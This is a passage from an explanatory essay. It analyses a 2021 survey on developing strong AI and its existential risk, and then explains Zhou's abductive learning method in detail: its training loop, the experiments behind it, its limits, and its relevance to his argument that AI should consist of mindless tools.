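Five years earlier, Zeng and Sun had surveyed people on whether anyone should develop strong AI. They collected 1,032 valid responses between 18 May and 14 July 2021. They posted the 13 questions publicly, shared them on WeChat, and invited experts through BAAI and three national societies, including Zhou's publisher, the China Computer Federation. About 29% of the respondents worked in AI, 27% worked in other natural sciences, and 5% were scholars in the humanities and social sciences.

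Among all respondents, 77.13% said strong AI should be developed and 68.41% said it posed an existential risk. Among the 63 who held academic honours, such as a fellowship of one of the societies, the figures were 79.03% and 72.13%. Support for developing strong AI was lowest among the humanities and social science scholars, at 63.64%.

Many people must have given both answers. Respondents could skip questions, and the percentages for those with honours correspond to 49 of 62 answers and 44 of 61. So at least 30 of the 63 wanted somebody to develop something they thought might end humanity. Zhou assumes that people should not run a grave risk for benefits they can get safely. These respondents either rejected that principle or thought that no safer route would bring the benefits. The benefits respondents named most often were higher productivity and relief from mental and repetitive work,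 and Zhou would say that tools can provide those. A few respondents also wrote that other means could bring the benefits of strong AI.

Respondents may also have found the risk easier to accept because it seemed far away. The most popular date for the arrival of strong AI was 2050. When asked which animal's level autonomous AI could reach by 2030, 21% of those with honours chose the fruit fly and only 5% chose humans. Some of them might answer differently now.

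The sample does not represent Chinese researchers as a whole. Anyone who came across the questionnaire could fill it in, and people who find strong AI exciting or frightening were probably more likely to do so. Huang, who is not neutral, took part in the early discussions and helped to reach the societies. The 63 respondents with honours are a better-defined group, but a few institutions helped to find them, so they are not representative of the profession either.

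A bigger obstacle to using the results against Zhou is that the survey's definition of strong AI covers ability but not consciousness. Somebody who wanted a supremely able tool with no mind could answer that people should develop strong AI and still agree with Zhou's essay. Some respondents considered consciousness anyway. A few thought strong AI impossible because machines cannot have consciousness or emotions, and some of those with honours listed self-awareness among its dangers. The 77% therefore includes both people who want better tools and people who would accept a machine with a mind, and the answers don't show how many there are of each. Zeng and Sun conclude that preventing the development of strong AI would go against the majority in their survey. That is true of strong AI as they defined it, but they did not ask about developing conscious machines, which is what Zhou opposes.

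## Abductive learning, the research Zhou pursues

In 2018, the year of his essay, Zhou and three colleagues at Nanjing described a method called abductive learning (反绎学习), in which a program learns to recognise things with the help of rules that people have written down. He was still publishing on it in 2025. He does not seem to have presented it as an alternative to strong AI. *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the main early paper on the method, does not mention strong AI. On the panel that Zhao recorded, Zhou argued for obedient tools without mentioning abductive learning. It is still reasonable to infer a link, since Zhou thinks AI should consist of tools and presumably believes he is building one.

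The earliest description of the method, *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018), complicates that inference. It presents abductive learning as a new direction for "approaching human-level learning ability", and human-level ability is part of what Zhou means by strong AI. He was clearly willing to take human abilities as a target, though this does not contradict his argument, since a program could learn as efficiently as a person and still have no mind.

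### Perception and reasoning

Programs that learn from data can recognise faces and speech, but it is hard to make them follow a given rule. Logic programs follow rules exactly, but people must first describe the world to them in symbols. A logic program can add 3 and 8, for example, but it cannot recognise the digits in photographs. Researchers have long wanted to combine the two approaches, and Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang (2020), in *迈向第三代人工智能* (Towards third-generation AI), called this a step that AI cannot avoid. Most earlier attempts favoured one side. Some used neural networks to imitate logic, usually only approximately, and others extended logic to handle probabilities but still needed people to supply the symbols.

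Zhou and his colleagues modelled abductive learning on an example from archaeology. In the early twentieth century, Charles Bowditch worked out the numbers on Maya tablets from Palenque, where the carvers had drawn many numerals as the heads of gods. He recognised a few signs, guessed the others from their appearance, and calculated the dates that his guesses implied. He first read one sign as a 9, but the dates came out wrong, so he tried numbers with similar signs until the numbers and dates all agreed.

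The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this kind of inference abduction. It goes from an observation and known rules to facts that would explain the observation. Suppose someone comes in with wet shoes. Wet grass would explain the shoes, and either rain or a sprinkler would explain the grass. If it did not rain last night, the sprinkler is the only explanation left. Unlike deduction, abduction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, because the real cause may be something the rules don't cover, such as a puddle the person stepped in.

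### The training loop

Abductive learning uses Bowditch's procedure to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier, f, takes an input x, such as a row of images, and outputs z, which consists of one symbol for each image. A knowledge base, KB, contains the rules. Each training input comes with its final answer, y, but without labels for the individual images.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Abductive Learning*, set out the loop as follows. The system checks whether z and KB together entail y, which means that y must be true if they are. Logicians write this as z ∧ KB ⊨ y. If the check fails, abduction lists every reading that would have led to the right answer:

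S = {z : z ∧ KB ⊨ y}

The system scores each reading in S by multiplying the probabilities that f assigns to its symbols. It picks the reading with the highest score and retrains f as though that reading were correct. It then repeats the process with the new classifier.

Suppose the training data give the sum of two handwritten digits as 10, and f classifies them as 3 and 8. Those add up to 11, so at least one label is wrong. Nine pairs of digits add up to 10, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). For the first image, f gives a probability of 0.5 to "3" and 0.4 to "2". For the second, it gives 0.9 to "8" and 0.05 to "7". The pair (2, 8) therefore scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, while (3, 7) scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. No other pair can score more than 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, the product of the probabilities left over for the two images. The system chooses (2, 8) and changes the first image's label from 3 to 2.

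The classifier had high confidence in the 8 and low confidence in the 3, so the system used arithmetic to determine the uncertain digit without anyone labeling either image. But if the images actually showed a 3 and an untidy 7, the system has trained f on two false labels.

The 2019 version solves a harder problem, because each equation is labeled only as correct or incorrect, and some of the rules are missing. The system has to infer those rules as well as the symbols. An untrained classifier might read all five images in an equation as 1, but five ones in a row are not an equation under any rule. The system then blanks out the symbols that may be wrong, leaving 1 _ 1 _ 1. The logic program fills the gaps to make 1 + 1 = 1 and adds a provisional rule that 1 + 1 gives 1. Overall, the system looks for the symbols and rules that fit as many equations as possible.

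It may blank out only a few symbols at a time. If it could blank out all of them, it could always invent an equation to fit the answer, and the images would no longer matter.

### The 2019 experiments

Dai and colleagues tested this version on equations made from images of four symbols: 0, 1, + and =. The equations were between 5 and 26 symbols long, with 300 of each length, or 6,600 in all. One set used images of ordinary handwritten characters. The other used characters from randomly chosen alphabets, so an unfamiliar letter might stand for 0.

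The system started with the knowledge that every equation had the form X + Y = Z, where X, Y and Z were strings of zeros and ones, and that the calculation worked digit by digit from the right. It was not given the results of 0 + 0, 0 + 1 or 1 + 1. There were 24 ways to match the classifier's outputs to the four symbols and 64 possible sets of calculation rules, which makes 1,536 combinations, not counting corrections to misread images.

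For comparison, the researchers trained three neural networks on the same equations: a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sequence in both directions; a transformer, the design behind today's language models; and a differentiable neural computer, which has an external memory. All three used the same kind of image-reading layers as the abductive system but did much worse, and their accuracy fell quickly towards random guessing on longer equations. Abductive learning found the correct rules and was much more accurate on long equations. It did about as well when trained only on the 1,200 shortest equations, of five to eight symbols, as when trained on all of them.

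This is good evidence that the loop works, but weaker evidence that it learns better than a neural network. The networks had to learn from examples that an equation has two sides and that addition runs from right to left. The abductive system had this knowledge built in, so the experiment largely measures how much that knowledge helps.

Forty volunteers also tried a simplified version of the task, with ten example equations and hints about the form of the calculation, and did worse than the program. They said they could easily tell the symbols apart. Dai and colleagues think people make mistakes when they have to check whether a set of rules is consistent. This is plausible, but the volunteers also saw far fewer examples than the program did.

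In another test, the program had to judge whether a chessboard was valid, given images of queens, castles and bishops and the rules for how they move. Three versions of abductive learning were right 97.6% to 98.1% of the time. A convolutional network, a standard design for recognising images, scored 73.6%, and the LSTM 51.3%.

The researchers also reused parts of a trained system on new tasks. A classifier already trained to read the handwritten symbols learned equations with a different operation, exclusive or, much faster than an untrained one, though both ended up about equally accurate. Rules learned from the unfamiliar alphabets also sped up learning on the handwritten equations. An ordinary network mixes shape recognition with arithmetic, so it is harder to reuse one without the other.

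### Speed and wrong labels

Logic takes up most of the running time. After each round of training, early versions typically queried the knowledge base hundreds of times to find out which symbols to change. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (Jia, Han and colleagues, 2025) cut this to five by adding a small network that estimates how likely each symbol is to be wrong, using the classifier's probabilities and the neighbouring symbols. If the chances of error for three symbols are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the most likely case is that only the third is wrong (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432), and the next most likely is that none is (0.288). The system tries only the five most likely cases.

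With five queries per round, this method reached 96.67% accuracy on the handwritten binary equations. The 2019 search procedure reached 61.22% under the same limit, which is far tighter than its usual one. The gains elsewhere were small. The new method scored 71.50% on the equations in unfamiliar alphabets, against 68.67% for the best of six other methods, and 72.00% against 71.33% on a third dataset.

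Faster searching does not help much if S contains too many readings. With N possible symbols and m images, S can contain up to N^m readings. Hu and colleagues give the example of two two-digit numbers that add up to 86. There are 87 such pairs, and only one matches the images. Each extra digit multiplies the number of pairs by roughly ten. If the system picks a wrong pair and retrains f on it, f becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

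They therefore introduce the rules in stages. The system begins with the rules for a few symbols and trains only on examples that contain those symbols. Once f recognises each of them better than chance, the system adds more rules. Hu and colleagues tested this on addition problems that replaced digits with photographs of objects, which are much harder to recognise than handwriting.

| Addition task | Accuracy, original method | Accuracy, staged rules | Training time, original method | Training time, staged rules |
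|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal, 1 digit | 70.05% | 71.77% | 12.6 min | 16.2 min |
| Decimal, 4 digits | 73.05% | 76.30% | 253.6 min | 132.6 min |
| Hexadecimal, 1 digit | 60.87% | 63.02% | 20.8 min | 16.4 min |
| Hexadecimal, 3 digits | 64.14% | 66.67% | 99.7 min | 55.5 min |

Staging made the simplest task slower but roughly halved the training time on the longest ones. It improved accuracy most, from 73.75% to 86.79%, on a chess problem where the answer is only whether any piece attacks another, which leaves a great many possible readings.

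Checking against the rules can't catch a misreading that fits them on every training example. If every pair of digits in a training set adds up to 10, a classifier that swaps 1 with 9, 2 with 8, 3 with 7 and 4 with 6 would always satisfy the rules, since 8 + 2 and 2 + 8 both equal 10, yet it would misread every digit except 5. More varied sums would expose the error, because the same swap turns 3 + 8, which is 11, into 7 + 2, which is 9.

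In *An Introduction to Abductive Learning*, Dai (2025) describes a condition under which the rules determine the symbols even if f starts untrained, which is that position must help to tell the symbols apart. Suppose each example has three binary digits, and the third is 1 only when the first two are both 1. The possible rows are 000, 010, 100 and 111. Three of the seven zeros come last, but only one of the five ones does, so position carries some information. Now suppose each example has two digits that are never both 1. The possible rows are 00, 01 and 10, and both symbols come first half the time, so f cannot use position to tell them apart. When the rules are weak in this way, Dai recommends starting with a well-trained f, because a poor classifier can leave the search stuck on a wrong answer.

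### Where the rules come from

Somebody also has to write the knowledge base. For addition this takes a few lines of code, and for some other tasks most of the material already exists. Dai describes a system for reading printed text that uses a dictionary of 115,320 words as its knowledge base. When the classifier reads "qute", which is not in the dictionary, the system compares "cute", "quite" and "quit" and chooses "quite" because it fits the image best. Researchers have also applied abductive learning to Chinese historical manuscripts.

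Court judgments are a more demanding case. Hu and colleagues used 687 criminal records. A small language model had to identify factors such as voluntary surrender or a repeat offence, and legal rules then turned those factors into a prison term. When half of the data went into preliminary training, introducing the rules in stages raised a standard accuracy score from 0.910 to 0.920. That gain is smaller than the original method's variation between runs, though the staged version needed about a third less text to reach its score. Someone still had to translate the law into logic, and judges' discretion is difficult to write down as a rule.

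Jia and colleagues admit that a complete knowledge base is impossible for complex tasks. If one existed, they add, nobody would need their search method, because the system could look up the answer. Researchers can partly make up for incomplete knowledge by having the system work out missing rules. Dai and the British computer scientist Stephen Muggleton gave a program lists of digit images with their totals, and it worked out both the digits and a procedure for adding up a list of any length. But the program already had an operation for adding two numbers. It is hard to say what the basic operations would be for a task like writing a tactful letter.

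### How it bears on the essay

Abductive learning produces the kind of tool Zhou says he wants. People can read its symbols and rules, so if a sentencing program recommends an absurd prison term, a lawyer can find out whether it misread the record or applied a bad rule. The classifier that reads the record is still opaque, so the lawyer can see that it found a voluntary surrender, but not why.

The method also fits Zhou's comparison with birds and aeroplanes, since it borrows an idea without copying the original. The idea of trial and error between seeing and calculating came from Bowditch, but the program carries it out with a search algorithm that does not resemble an archaeologist's thinking.

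But researchers have already used abductive learning in an autonomous system. Dai describes an agent, published in 2025, that moves around a simple maze in which it may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It sees only images and isn't told that keys or doors matter. When it gets stuck, it explores until it has some successful runs, uses abductive learning to infer an intermediate state worth reaching, and then trains itself to reach that state. After training on five mazes, it could handle many of the features of fifty new ones, while an ordinary agent had not reliably learned even the first five.

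The designers chose the final goal, so the agent did not set its own goals in the full sense, but abductive learning let it work out its own intermediate steps. The rules in a knowledge base restrict how a program interprets its inputs. They restrict its actions only if somebody writes rules about actions and makes the program follow them when it runs.

Language models have meanwhile advanced much further by a different method. Dai lists models that reason step by step among the other ways of combining learning with reasoning. To show the weakness of language models, he asks them how many words their reply contains. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 12 in a sentence of ten words. By late 2026, language models had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and had written some of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

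Those proofs resemble abductive learning in that a neural network makes guesses and strict logic rejects the bad ones. But Lean's logic and library of known results work for any theorem, whereas abductive learning needs new rules for each task. A language model has also learned a great deal from its training text, which Dai estimates at 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) or more for GPT-5. The 2025 addition experiments used at most 16 symbols. Abductive learning still has an advantage where data are scarce and good rules exist, as the 1,200 short equations showed.

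Neither kind of check confirms that the symbols correctly represent what they are meant to. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Similarly, a knowledge base that confirms 2 and 8 make 10 can't confirm that the first image shows a 2.

Because language models can do much more, they are the more important test of Zhou's claim that tools without minds are enough. They are also much harder to inspect. If researchers had insisted on readable symbols and rules, they would probably have given up most of what AI could do by 2026. Zhou's essay did not include that requirement, since a machine can be opaque without having a mind.
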